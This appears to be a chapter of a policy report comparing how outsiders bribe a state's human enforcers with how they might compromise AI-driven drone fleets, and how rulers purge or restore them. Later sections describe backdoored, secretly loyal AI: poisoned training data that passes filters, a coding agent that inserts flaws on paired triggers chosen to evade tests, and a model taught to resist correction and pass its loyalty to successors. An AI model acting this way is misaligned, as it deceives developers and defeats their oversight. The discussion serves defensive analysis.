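None of these prices is for an exploit against a weapon. Anyone can buy a phone or download Chrome and practise on it, but an outsider may have to capture a military drone to examine its software. He also needs a way to reach the drones in service, and his access has to last until he wants to use it. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw has no fixed price because its value depends on turning it into lasting access for a particular buyer. The advertised price of an exploit may therefore be only a small part of *F*.

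### Why identical machines fail together

The low cost per machine depends on one attack working against the whole fleet. Scharre (2016) gave an early account of this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He had helped establish American policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon (Markoff, 2016, *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*). Scharre argued that armed forces should consider the damage that all the weapons of one type could do before anyone stopped them, because a flaw in one probably exists in the rest. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same one in the same way.

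Scharre describes an accident that shows how this can happen. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Crossing the line had much the same effect as triggering a backdoor, though nobody had attacked the planes. Testers had missed the fault, and sending more F-22s would only have put more of them in danger.

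Scharre expected enemies to try hard to hack autonomous weapons and turn them on their owners. A soldier who heard a radio order to attack his own side would probably suspect a trick, but a weapon lacks the wider understanding needed to recognize the order as absurd. Scharre therefore wanted a person to approve each attack where possible, so that one failure would not lead straight to the next. He compared this to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. An attack that also locked out the operators would defeat the protection of human approval, unless the operators were close enough to disable the weapon by hand.

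People can also fail together, as Scharre's own example of the Patriot air-defence system shows. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. Scharre credits the crews with regaining control before more aircraft were lost. But in the first case the crew had approved the shot, and an army investigation criticised Patriot crews in general for trusting the system without question. Soldiers who have the same training and see the same misleading screen vary less than Scharre's argument suggests.

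Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) had made a similar argument about office computers in *CyberInsecurity*. They called the dominance of Microsoft Windows a monoculture, like a region where every farmer grows the same crop and one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. A spare computer is useful when the first one breaks down by chance, but not when both have the same flaw and an attack can reach both. The Nimda and Slammer worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to run the same software. Six months before Slammer appeared, Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it used, but many users had not installed the fix.

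The trade association that published *CyberInsecurity* had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, so it had its own reasons to promote the argument. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting firm @Stake after co-writing the report. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft later added some diversity to Windows by scrambling parts of its code, so that an attack that worked on one computer might fail on the next. This kind of scrambling would not remove a backdoor from an AI model, because every copy would still have learned the same behaviour.

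Exploit sellers also seem to prefer widely used software. *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026) describes a study by the Russian security firm BI.ZONE of exploits advertised on underground sites between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%. But another 37% were for a wide variety of other products, including payment terminals and internet phone systems, so exploits for less common systems are also offered for sale.

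### Splitting the fleet among three models

A ruler can give up some of the convenience of identical machines to make a total loss less likely. Suppose he divides his fleet equally among three models that have nothing in common, and an outsider attacks all three, with a 10% chance of success against each.

| Share of the fleet lost | Chance with one model | Chance with three independent models |
|---|---|---|
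| None | 90% | 72.9% |
| One third | 0% | 24.3% |
| Two thirds | 0% | 2.7% |
| All | 10% | 0.1% |

With his machines split among three models, the ruler still loses 10% of them on average. But the chance of losing a majority falls from 10% to 2.8%, while the chance of losing at least some rises from 10% to 27.1%. The split protects him against an outsider who must disable most of the army to stage a coup. It makes him more vulnerable to a smuggler who needs one unguarded stretch of border, or a spy who can learn the same secrets from any of the three models.

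The outsider also has to pay for three attacks. If each costs $50 million, the expected cost per machine in a fleet of 100,000 rises from $5,000 to $15,000, and the break-even fleet grows to 150,000. The ruler pays more too, because he needs three sets of engineers, tests and signing keys. If he split one security budget among the three models and the chance of a successful attack on each rose to 20%, the chance of losing a majority would be 10.4%, slightly higher than with a single well-guarded model, and his average loss would double.

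Using two models may not protect a fleet enough. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry, and thought this would end the risk of monoculture. If a ruler followed that rule by dividing his fleet equally between two models, and had an independent 10% chance of losing each, he would have only a 1% chance of losing every machine. But he would have a 19% chance of losing at least half of them, compared with 10% if he used a single model. Geer and colleagues were mainly worried about worms, which spread less easily when half of the computers they reach are immune, but an outsider who attacks each model separately doesn't need the attack to spread between them.

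All these figures depend on the models being independent, which is hard to achieve. Three developers may train on the same web pages, and the experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor suggests that an outsider could poison several models with one set of pages. The models may also receive updates from the same server or run inside the same targeting software. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, Palantir continued to run the system.

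Suppose each model still has a 10% chance of being compromised, including a 5% chance of an attack through something that all three share. The chance of losing a majority is then 5.8%, about twice the figure for independent models. Adding a fourth or fifth model would not bring it below 5%. Once the risk is close to 5%, a ruler would gain more from a second update server or a second source of training data than from another model.

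### Partial control, commanders and cascades

The formula for a fleet assumes that a successful attack gives the outsider every machine, but some will be switched off, waiting for an update or out of the trigger's reach. The SolarWinds intruders, for example, went on to hack only a small fraction of the customers who downloaded their code. If only a fifth of a fleet responds to the outsider, the cost per usable machine is five times as high, and the break-even fleet size rises from 50,000 machines to 250,000. The attack may also make the machines do only one thing, such as ignore a marked vehicle, whereas a bribed guard can follow new instructions.

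The number of enforcers turned is a poor measure of success unless they can do similar things. A street camera can't open a gate as a guard can, and an armed drone may do more damage than a whole platoon.

The formula for bribery has the opposite fault, because an outsider may not have to approach every soldier. Suppose a commander can order 100 men to stay in their barracks. If he takes $1 million, the outsider pays the same as for 100 separate bribes, but the chance that nobody reports the outsider is 98% instead of 13%. If the commander takes only $100,000, each man costs $1,000, and a fleet would need 500,000 machines for an attack on it to be as cheap per machine. A hierarchy therefore gives a human force something like the shared weakness of a fleet. But the men can still disobey the commander, as some Ukrainian troops did when they fought without waiting for orders.

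Surrenders can make bribery cheaper still. In the earlier example of 100 Afghan commanders, the falling price cut the outsider's total bill by about two-thirds. The chance of a report also falls as the government weakens, since an officer gains little by informing a ruler who may soon lose power. Once people start to change sides, *nb* therefore overstates the cost of bribery and (1 − *r*)ⁿ understates the chance of keeping it secret.

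Machines don't lose confidence in this way, so a drone with fuel and orders will keep fighting for a government its soldiers have abandoned. But technicians have to charge and repair it, and someone has to keep its passwords secret. These people can see the government losing as well as the soldiers can, and one of them may hand over the fleet for far less than $50 million.

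## Who is able to turn a state's enforcers

The Taliban paid some surrendering policemen only $130 each, but most other outsiders couldn't have bought the surrender of the same posts at any price. A foreign intelligence service with $50 million would have had no village elders to carry its offer, and besieged commanders would have had little reason to believe its promise of safety. The money also wouldn't have given it control of a drone fleet unless it had people who could break into the fleet's software without alerting the owner.

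### What each route demands

Bribing the men at a checkpoint requires someone who can reach them and whose word they trust, which usually means someone local. Recruiting officers for later use takes years and a good knowledge of the country and its language. Russia found this easier in Ukraine than most states would have, because many senior officers there spoke Russian and had served in the Soviet forces.

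An outsider who wants to compromise a model or an update needs access to something such as the training data, a build server or a signing key. He also needs expertise in a system he may never have seen working, and he must keep the compromise hidden until he uses it. The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils lost more than two years of work when a developer noticed it within weeks of its release.

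The table gives a rough judgement of how well placed each kind of outsider is to turn a state's enforcers. Some outsiders belong in more than one row, as Russia does in Ukraine.

| Outsider | Bribing enforcers | Recruiting officers over years | Compromising a model or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel group | Strong where it can besiege posts | Possible through relatives and old comrades | Weak without a technician or foreign sponsor |
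| Criminal group | Strong along its smuggling routes | Strong where it shares profits with officials | Can buy tools and employees' access, but knows little about weapons |
| Neighbouring state | Strong in border areas | Often strong | Depends on its cyber forces |
| Supplier | Rarely needs to | Rarely needs to | Already has access and expertise |
| Distant cyber power | Weak without local partners | Slow, but possible | Strong |

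Criminal groups usually have different aims from the others. A smuggler wants officials to ignore his cargo every week and doesn't want the state to fall, so he gains most from a lasting arrangement with them. InSight Crime's *5 Criminal Figures Who Helped Develop Venezuela's System of Corruption* (2026) profiles people who helped build such arrangements inside the country's government.

### The case that automation disarms rebels

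Suppose a ruler replaces the police at a thousand checkpoints with cameras and armed drones. Rebels could no longer besiege the posts and negotiate their surrender one by one, as the Taliban did. To take over all thousand checkpoints, they would need engineers, a captured machine to practise on and a way into the ruler's update system. Few rebel groups have these things, but a handful of states have all of them. A few foreign governments could therefore exploit the ruler's main weakness, while the people he governs could not.

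Rebels could still use decoys and printed patterns against individual machines, or bribe the technicians who charge and repair them. A foreign sponsor could also give rebels a finished attack, though the sponsor would decide when they could use it. The argument also assumes that the skill to attack software stays scarce, but in 2026 AI made parts of that skill much easier to obtain.

### AI and the spread of attack skills

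Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes its officials as saying that attackers had become quicker and more persistent at low cost. They were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software that lets a model plan an attack, run hacking tools and try again when it fails. In one case, an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina as the target and asked the model to find a way in. It found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes, without instructions on how to search.

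Anthropic studied accounts that had misused its models, and it expects this surrounding software to become what distinguishes the most dangerous attackers. If so, a rebel group could get much of those attackers' advantage by obtaining a good framework. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use a framework called Artex.

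But the NCSC also said that these attackers exploited only known weaknesses, with tools that offered nothing new to a typical attacker. Their attacks were noisy enough to detect easily, and good security practice could have prevented nearly all of them. An outsider with a cheap framework can break into a careless police force more easily than before, but that is weak evidence that he could reach the server that signs an army's drone updates.

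Stronger models provide better evidence that rare skills are spreading. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, covers Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. Using about fifteen tests, Epoch AI estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits (likely range 3 to 13 months). It was unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Anthropic's programme had also paid for far more searching. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw.

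For an outsider, the models' improvement at building exploits matters more than their improvement at finding flaws. Earlier models could already find many flaws, but turning a flaw into a working attack took specialists, whom states could hire more easily than rebels could.

By December two newer models had gone further. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168, not much more than the Taliban paid a policeman to go home. Unlike the attackers the NCSC had described in November,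 the models devised new techniques when they met obstacles.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so a rebel who rented one of them could not expect the same help. The network also had no people or AI agents responding to the attack, and AISI had switched off an important Windows protection. Even so, the result overtakes the NCSC's 2025 forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The NCSC called the advance a major step change on the day AISI published the result.

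States also benefit from these tools. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that by mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous attacks against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen, a consultancy, urges the US government to invest more in such capabilities, so it has some interest in emphasising the danger.

### Reaching an isolated military network

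An army can keep its most important systems on networks with no connection to the internet. Zero Energy ran entirely on its owner's premises, and in that respect it resembled a closed military network more than most company networks do. But the models in AISI's test started on a computer with access to the network, so they did not have to cross that gap. A mistake in the router's settings also let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test is therefore more useful for judging what an attacker could do once inside than for judging whether he could get in.

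Getting into a closed network still takes an insider, a corrupt update or physical access to a machine. Even then, the outsider may be unable to send further commands, as happened with the SolarWinds customers whose servers had no internet access. An attack on isolated drones would have to carry its own instructions or wait for a trigger that the drones could sense. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens, so an outsider who wanted an AI agent to improvise inside a closed network would probably have to smuggle in a powerful computer too.

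AI can help much more with preparation. Rebels who had captured a drone could use a model to search the drone's software for flaws. But expertise is only one of the things they lack. Suppose an attack works only if the outsider gets access, has enough skill and stays hidden, and that these three conditions are independent. The figures below are invented.

| Outsider | Access | Skill | Staying hidden | Success |
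|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels | 2% | 10% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Rebels with AI | 2% | 90% | 50% | 0.9% |
| Rebels with a bribed technician | 40% | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Rebels with both | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Cyber power | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |

AI makes the rebels nine times as likely to succeed, but the cyber power is still 20 times as likely to succeed as they are. In this example, a bribed technician helps the rebels more than the best model does, and with both they are as likely to succeed as the cyber power. Cheaper AI could therefore make local contacts more valuable to an outsider, who no longer needs a team of experts to exploit the access an insider provides.

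### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, at a compound in Caracas. The CIA had secretly sent a small team to Venezuela in August 2025 to track his movements and had a source inside his government, according to *Inside the operation* by Liptak, Khurshudyan and colleagues. The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro* reports that the source could get close to Maduro and that the CIA also used stealth drones.

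In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency's cyber operations had produced a "flawless intelligence picture" for the raid. Defense One's *CIA cyber intelligence helped US forces capture Maduro, deputy director says* (2026) notes that he didn't name the systems involved, so it is unclear whether they included cameras or other machine enforcers. Ellis had a reason to stress the contribution of the CIA's cyber centre, because he was explaining why the agency had just given it a higher status. People briefed on the raid told the New York Times that a cyber operation had cut power to parts of the city.

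The Americans still needed a great deal of force. About 150 aircraft took part, and some bombed air defences so that helicopters could reach the compound. Gunfire hit one helicopter, and about half a dozen American soldiers were injured. The Standard's *How Cuba was blindsided by the operation to capture Maduro* (2026) reports that 32 Cubans assigned to protect Maduro and 23 Venezuelan troops were killed.

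Maduro relied on Cuban guards because he feared betrayal by Venezuelans. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), Cuba first sent bodyguards and advisers after a 2002 coup attempt against his predecessor, Hugo Chávez, and also reorganised Venezuela's army and spy agencies. This arrangement seems to have worked against local opponents. Goodman of the Associated Press reported that in 2020 exiles planned to send about 300 armed volunteers from Colombia to raid military bases and start a rebellion. The force that landed was short of money and had no support from the American government. Maduro's Cuban-backed intelligence network had apparently infiltrated it, according to an Associated Press report carried by CKOM. The raid failed, which strengthened Maduro at least briefly.

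The exiles of 2020 had local knowledge and included deserters from Maduro's own forces, but they could not hide their plan or defeat his troops. The United States had the aircraft and hackers they lacked, but it still used a human source against Maduro. The CIA also had a human source in the operation against Khamenei, so the leading cyber powers still need people close to the ruler.

### Claims that guards stood aside

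The weak response of Venezuela's forces made people suspect a larger betrayal, though none of the following claims has been proved. Gatekeepers News, citing unnamed sources, claims that someone told the outer guards to stand down and that the commandos simply walked in. The blogger miguelsantosgarc, in *Divergent Accounts Emerge Over Fate of Maduro’s Former Head*, relays an allegation that the head of the presidential guard switched off air defences and supplied coordinates, but calls it unconfirmed. Diaz (2026), in *Venezuelan Journalist Suggests Cuban Guards of Maduro Were Likely Eliminated*, reports a suggestion that Venezuelan agents killed the Cuban guards.

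The gunfire contradicts the story that the Americans did not have to fight their way in. But it doesn't rule out bribery, because Cubans may have done the shooting while some Venezuelans stood aside. The Venezuelan deaths are also inconclusive, since air strikes may have killed men who never had a chance to resist.

The Americans seem not to have counted on a mass defection. In early December, officials thought Maduro was losing support, but that belief faded and planning for the operation began, according to Liptak and colleagues. Venezuela's forces may also have been unprepared. On 28 December the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, proposed cancelling Christmas leave and raising readiness across the country, and Maduro ignored the warning, according to an intelligence report described in *Un informe de inteligencia revela que Nicolás Maduro ignoró una alerta militar* (Barráez, 2026).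 That account also clears Padrino of blame. On the public evidence, the United States had at least one well-placed informer, but nobody has shown that it paid the guards to stand aside.

### From local outsiders to distant ones

An outsider who wants to win over human enforcers needs the cooperation of many people who live under the ruler. The marines in Manila stopped because a crowd was willing to kneel in front of their vehicles. If armed drones had come instead, the crowd could have appealed only to whoever controlled them. A foreign power that had compromised the drones could have grounded them without any Filipino's support, or left them flying if it preferred Marcos. Automation could therefore deprive a population of one means of ending a regime while giving a foreign government a new one.

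This shift wouldn't always make people worse off. Local outsiders can bring down a government that many people want to keep, as the Taliban did, and a foreign power might disable a dictator's drones just when protesters needed it to. But the foreign power would choose the moment to suit its own interests. It could also leave the ruler in power and use the threat of disabling his drones to win concessions. He would then have more reason to please the foreign power and less to please his own soldiers.

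Foreign intervention may change little, as in Venezuela. After a U.S. raid removed Nicolás Maduro, his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and his closest confidants stayed in the country, according to CBS News' *Most of Nicolás Maduro's top aides remain in Venezuela* (2026). President Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela and talked about access to its oil. The raid gave Venezuelans no say in who would command Maduro's enforcers next.

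Other powers may want to copy the US raid that captured Maduro. Defense One's *US spy agencies contributed to operation that captured Maduro* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner, who asked what would now stop China from claiming the same right over Taiwan's leaders, or Vladimir Putin from abducting Ukraine's president. His question was about law and precedent, but few states could assemble the informers, hackers and aircraft for such a raid. Russia had years to recruit officers in Ukraine and still failed to take Kyiv.

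## Purging people and restoring machines after a compromise

A ruler who survives an attempt to turn his enforcers, whether they are people or machines, has to detect the compromise, contain it, find out how far it reaches, remove whatever is compromised, replace it and check the replacement.

### Ukraine's dismissals in July 2022

Oleh Kulinich, the SBU general accused of suppressing warnings of the invasion, ran the service's Crimea department, which worked from mainland Ukraine after the annexation. President Zelensky dismissed him on 2 March 2022, but investigators arrested him only on 16 July. In an address the next day, *Actions and inaction of every official in the security sector* (2022), Zelensky said investigators had documented what Kulinich did before and after his dismissal. The dismissal ended his official access, and the delay gave investigators time to see whom he was working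 with.

In the same address, Zelensky said Ukraine had opened 651 criminal cases over suspected treason or collaboration by staff of prosecutors' offices and other law enforcement bodies. The authorities had served a notice of suspicion, which formally makes someone a suspect, in 198 of those cases. He added that more than 60 employees of the SBU and the prosecutors' offices had stayed in occupied territory and were working against Ukraine.

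Zelensky suspended the prosecutor general, Iryna Venediktova, and the head of the SBU, Ivan Bakanov, a childhood friend who had managed Zelensky's television company. Parliament dismissed them two days later. The decree on Bakanov cited a rule about neglect of duty that causes deaths or other serious consequences, but did not accuse him of treason, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian President Zelenskyy fires PG Venediktova and SBU chief Bakanov*. Zelensky then announced that he was deciding whether to dismiss 28 more SBU officials for "unsatisfactory work results", as Babel's *The president announced the dismissal of 28 SBU officials* reports.

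Dismissing someone for poor work takes less proof than convicting him of treason, so a president can act within days. An innocent official who is dismissed loses his job but doesn't go to prison. But the low standard makes it easy to get rid of rivals during a security scare. The public could not tell from Zelensky's explanation whether any of the 28 officials had dealt with Russia.

A ruler also has to trust the replacements. In 2020 Oleksiy Symonenko, the new acting prosecutor general, had taken a bribery case against one of Zelensky's deputy chiefs of staff away from independent investigators and given it to the SBU, which buried it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky fires prosecutor general Venediktova, security service chief Bakanov*. This suggests he was willing to protect the president's staff, but it doesn't show he would be good at catching Russian agents.

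### What followed in court

The number of cases kept growing. By September 2025 the State Bureau of Investigation, which investigates officials, had 1,591 cases against law enforcement officers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *We are investigating 2,758 cases against traitors and collaborators* (2025). By 31 July 2026 it had served notices of suspicion on 1,377 law enforcement employees (Korrespondent.net, 2026). This count includes 236 prison staff, 137 civil protection workers and 55 tax officials, because the bureau defines law enforcement broadly. The bureau had sent 1,556 indictments to court, some against people outside law enforcement, but did not say how many had ended in conviction.

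Most of the law enforcement suspects had stayed in occupied areas and started to cooperate with Russia. In 1,142 of the bureau's cases, courts had allowed it to investigate suspects in their absence. Prosecuting these people may deter others, but it does little to find agents who are still in their posts, because these suspects had already left Ukraine's service.

Some defendants have received long sentences. An appeal court upheld a life sentence for a former chief district prosecutor in Mykolaiv who gave Russia information about Ukrainian forces, according to the SBU. He offered his help after the invasion began, so a search for existing recruits in 2021 would not have found him. *Treason and collaborationism* (2025), from the Prosecutor General's Office, reports 15-year sentences for two former officers who joined the occupation police in Melitopol and Kherson.

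Cases against more senior people have moved slowly. Investigators finished Kulinich's case in April 2023 but had to ask a court to limit the time he spent reading the file, and the case reached trial only that July, according to Romanenko (2023), in *Former head of Ukrainian Security Service in Crimea to stand trial*. UNN's *Court extends preventive measure for ex-head of SBU in Crimea Kulinich* later reported that a court had extended his custody by 60 days. Zelensky dismissed Roman Dudin as head of the SBU in Kharkiv in May 2022, but Dudin's indictment also did not reach court until July 2023. He later posted bail of over 4.2 million hryvnias, but officers detained him on a new charge as he left the jail, according to Zaikova, in *New suspicions announced against former head of SBU in the Kharkiv region*.

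The dismissals also missed at least one important agent. Dmytro Koziura, the colonel whom the FSB had recruited in Vienna, kept his access until the SBU identified him in a later investigation. Ukrinform's *No Russian spies infiltrate Ukraine’s defense intelligence during war* reports that his handlers had "frozen" him for a time after recruiting him. An inactive agent leaves little for an investigator to find. After identifying him, the SBU restricted what he could see while using him to mislead Russia. The Kyiv Independent reports that a court sentenced him to life in prison in June 2026.

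A purge can also remove people whose disloyalty is never proven. In July 2025 the SBU detained Viktor Husarov, a detective at the National Anti-Corruption Bureau, and said he belonged to a large Russian spy network. He spent five months in jail. In June 2026 a court closed the treason case for lack of evidence, and a lesser charge about his handling of information lapsed because too much time had passed, according to Babel's *The court closed the case of NABU detective Gusarov*. The SBU had arrested him during searches of the anti-corruption agencies, which investigate senior officials, so its motives deserve some suspicion.

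The SBU has continued to check its own staff. In 2026 it said it had detained an officer for passing information from law enforcement databases to outsiders, and had named two others as suspects in smuggling conscripts across the border. The two smuggling suspects could be a danger even if they weren't Russian agents, because Russia could threaten to expose an officer who took bribes.

### The Soviet military purge of 1937 and 1938

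The Soviet Union searched for spies far less carefully. In June 1937 a secret court tried Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders for plotting with Nazi Germany. Interrogators had used torture to get confessions. The trial lasted one day, and executioners shot all eight within hours. At least five of the officers who sat as judges later died in the purge. No credible evidence of the plot has emerged, and the Soviet supreme court cleared the eight men in 1957.

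The Soviet armed forces discharged about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 but had taken back about 11,600 of them by May 1940. Three of the army's five marshals died in the purge. The historian Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin really believed foreign agents had infiltrated the army. If so, he was trying to solve a problem any ruler can face, but his police used a method that could not distinguish spies from loyal officers.

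Interrogators forced prisoners to name accomplices. If each prisoner named three new people and the police arrested them all, one arrest would lead to 1,092 more within six rounds, even if nobody was a spy.

A much fairer investigation would still accuse many innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose an army has 100,000 officers, 100 of them spies, and its investigators suspect 90% of the spies but also 1% of the loyal officers. The suspects will be 90 spies and 999 loyal officers, so only about one in twelve is guilty. Investigators need further evidence to separate the two groups, and confessions under torture can't provide it because loyal officers confess too.

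The purge probably contributed to the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in the winter of 1939–40, when more than 100,000 Soviet soldiers died fighting a far smaller army. But the Red Army was expanding so fast that it would have been short of experienced officers anyway. The purge was also partly reversible, because some of the arrested officers had not been shot. Police arrested Konstantin Rokossovsky in 1937 and released him in 1940, and he went on to command one of the Soviet army groups at Stalingrad.

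Stalin may still have thought the purge worthwhile, since no general ever tried to overthrow him. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in Egorov and Sonin's model. But killing and imprisoning so many commanders harmed the country far more than the spies among them are known to have.

An outsider could try to provoke a purge. According to an old story, German intelligence forged documents to incriminate Tukhachevsky. The prosecution used no such documents at his trial, and historians doubt that they played much part in his death. But forged evidence could work on a ruler who already suspects his generals, and it would cost far less than recruiting a general.

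### Isolation and key revocation

A ruler can wipe a drone's memory without first proving that it was compromised. His engineers can isolate the machines, revoke stolen keys, roll back the software or retrain the model, but each remedy works only under certain conditions.

Isolation means disconnecting the machines from their networks so that an outsider can't send commands or collect stolen information. It works quickly, but it doesn't stop a backdoor triggered by something a drone's camera detects. It can also help an outsider who wanted the drones out of action for one night, because a ruler who grounds them gives him the same result as a successful attack. He might even get this result by falsely claiming to have planted a backdoor.

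To revoke a stolen signing key, the maker sends every machine an order to stop trusting it. The machines must be able to check that the order is genuine, and a signature from the stolen key isn't enough, because the thief could use that key to revoke the owner's other keys. A careful maker therefore keeps a second, more powerful key offline and uses it only to approve or revoke the keys for everyday updates. A drone with no working link won't receive the order and will go on accepting the thief's software.

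Revocation also affects genuine software that the maker signed with the old key. If engineers know when the thief got the key, they can let machines accept signatures from before that date, as long as an independent record proves when the maker signed each file. The date in the file itself is not proof, because the thief can write any date. Without a reliable date, the maker has to review everything it signed with that key and sign it again with a new one.

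### Rollback and retraining

Rollback requires a copy made before the outsider altered the machine. Suppose he is equally likely to have got in during any of the last twelve months. A copy from six months ago then has a 50% chance of being clean, and one from nine months ago has a 75% chance. Only a copy at least a year old is certain to be clean, but it lacks a year of repairs, including fixes for flaws that other attackers may now know about.

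Debian faced this problem after the XZ backdoor. It first reverted XZ to version 5.4.5, which predated the backdoor but included other work by Jia Tan, the attacker. A developer then argued for reverting to a version from before Tan's first contribution. That would have discarded about two years of ordinary improvements and might have broken programs that relied on them.

Many devices also block the installation of old software, so that an attacker can't bring back a version with known flaws. To roll these devices back to a clean version, their maker has to give that version a new number and sign it again. Rollback replaces only the software it covers, so an attacker who has altered a lower layer, such as the code that starts the machine, may be able to compromise the restored version too.

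For an AI model, the clean copy is a set of weights saved before the tampering. If someone swapped the weights on a server, the developer can restore the original file and compare hashes. But if poisoned documents were in the data from the start of training, no copy from that run is safe, and the developer has to retrain.

Retraining works only if the developer first removes the poisoned documents, because training on them again would probably plant the same backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what those documents look like may have to discard whole sources of data. Training the existing model a little more on clean data takes less computing, but backdoors have survived such training. The developer also has to audit the new model, and audits can miss a secret loyalty.

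The repair must then reach the machines. If the outsider controls the update server, he can block the repair or send a false one, and a compromised drone may falsely report that it has installed the repair. Technicians can avoid this by loading the software by hand. At half an hour per drone, 200 technicians working eight hours a day would need about a month to restore 100,000 drones.

### Software written by a compromised model

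Restoring a model doesn't undo its earlier work. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate this with a fictional attack set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the passwords of several engineers at an AI company and study how the company filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that can pass the filter.

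The company trains a coding agent on this material. When the agent recognises signs of American software, such as a naming style that federal contractors use, it adds subtle security flaws, but rarely enough that its error rate looks normal. The attackers could also require two triggers at once, such as American code and the name of a particular agency, so that the developer's own tests would be unlikely to activate the behaviour.

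In the scenario, millions of programmers use the agent for nine months before researchers at the company discover the backdoor. The company can withdraw the agent that day, but every system its users updated in those months is suspect. The government and private companies have to rewrite years of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

Engineers may not need to rewrite everything. They don't have to know whether a flaw was planted or accidental, because they would want to fix it either way. They could also run the compromised agent with and without its trigger, study the flaws it adds, and use an unrelated model to search for similar ones. But if the agent planted 20,000 flaws and the search found 95% of them, 1,000 would remain, and an attacker needs only one in the right place. An attacker who had already used a flaw to enter a network could also have created accounts or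 stolen keys there, and fixing the flaw would not undo that.

Human agents leave similar problems behind. Kulinich allegedly helped Andrii Naumov become head of the SBU's internal security department, so dismissing Kulinich alone would not have been enough. Investigators also have to review the people an agent appointed, the inquiries he closed and the secrets he passed on. They can replace the appointees and reopen the inquiries, but Russia will still have the secrets.

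### Banerjee's case that secret loyalties are easier to counter

Banerjee argued in May 2026 that secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. Somebody has to plant a secret loyalty, whereas training can produce misalignment without anyone intending it, and may do so again in the next model for the same reasons.

Loyalty to a person or state is easier to test for than misalignment in general, because auditors can check a model for loyalty to each of the few likely beneficiaries, whereas nobody can list every goal that a misaligned model might have. Banerjee estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates for the beneficiary, including leaders of hostile states, senior American and allied officials, and heads of AI companies. Adding technical staff with access to training brings the total to between 500 and 2,000.

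A short list of names isn't enough, though, because auditors also have to guess which situation activates the loyalty. The earlier example used 2,000 conversations per suspect. At that rate, testing 25 suspects would take 50,000 conversations, which a government could manage, but testing 2,000 suspects would take 4 million.

Banerjee also proposes having models from different companies check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to get into every company. Misalignment, by contrast, could affect all the models at once if the companies share the same unsolved technical problem. Poisoned web pages could also compromise the models of every company that trains on them. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to check its work.

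Another advantage is that a company can remove the attacker. If it finds that one of its engineers planted a loyalty in a model, it can dismiss him, report him to the police and train a new model with more confidence. This depends on identifying the right person, which nobody has publicly done for the XZ attack. Banerjee accepts that states are harder to keep out than individuals, and a state that loses one recruit can look for another.

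Banerjee expects attackers to use a company's own AI research agents to do the difficult training work. Their instructions would then be in the company's logs, in ordinary language that a monitor could understand. The logs would not help against someone who prepared poisoned documents on his own computers. Defenders could also reproduce a known attack method and learn what traces it leaves in a model, though he calls this a weak argument because such traces may not exist.

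An attacker also has to make the loyalty last. If he plants it in the ninth month of a year's training, the remaining three months might erase it, so Banerjee thinks the attacker would have to teach the model to resist correction too. Companies keep training models after release, so even loyalty planted at the end of the year might be erased later.

But the same process becomes dangerous once AI models train their successors, because a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on. Replacing it with the company's next version would then not remove the loyalty. The company would have to return to a model from before the loyalty appeared and retrain without using any later model.

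These points make a fairly good case that secret loyalties are easier to counter than misalignment, but a ruler needs to know whether he can counter them at all. Banerjee does not claim that countering them is easy, and he isn't confident that the leading companies do the monitoring his argument relies on.

### Comparing the two remedies

| | Purging people | Restoring machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to dismiss someone, often years to convict | Hours or weeks with a clean copy, months if a large model needs retraining |
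| False accusations | Innocent people lose jobs, freedom or their lives | Clean machines are out of service for a while |
| Lost skill | Years of experience | Improvements made since the last clean copy |
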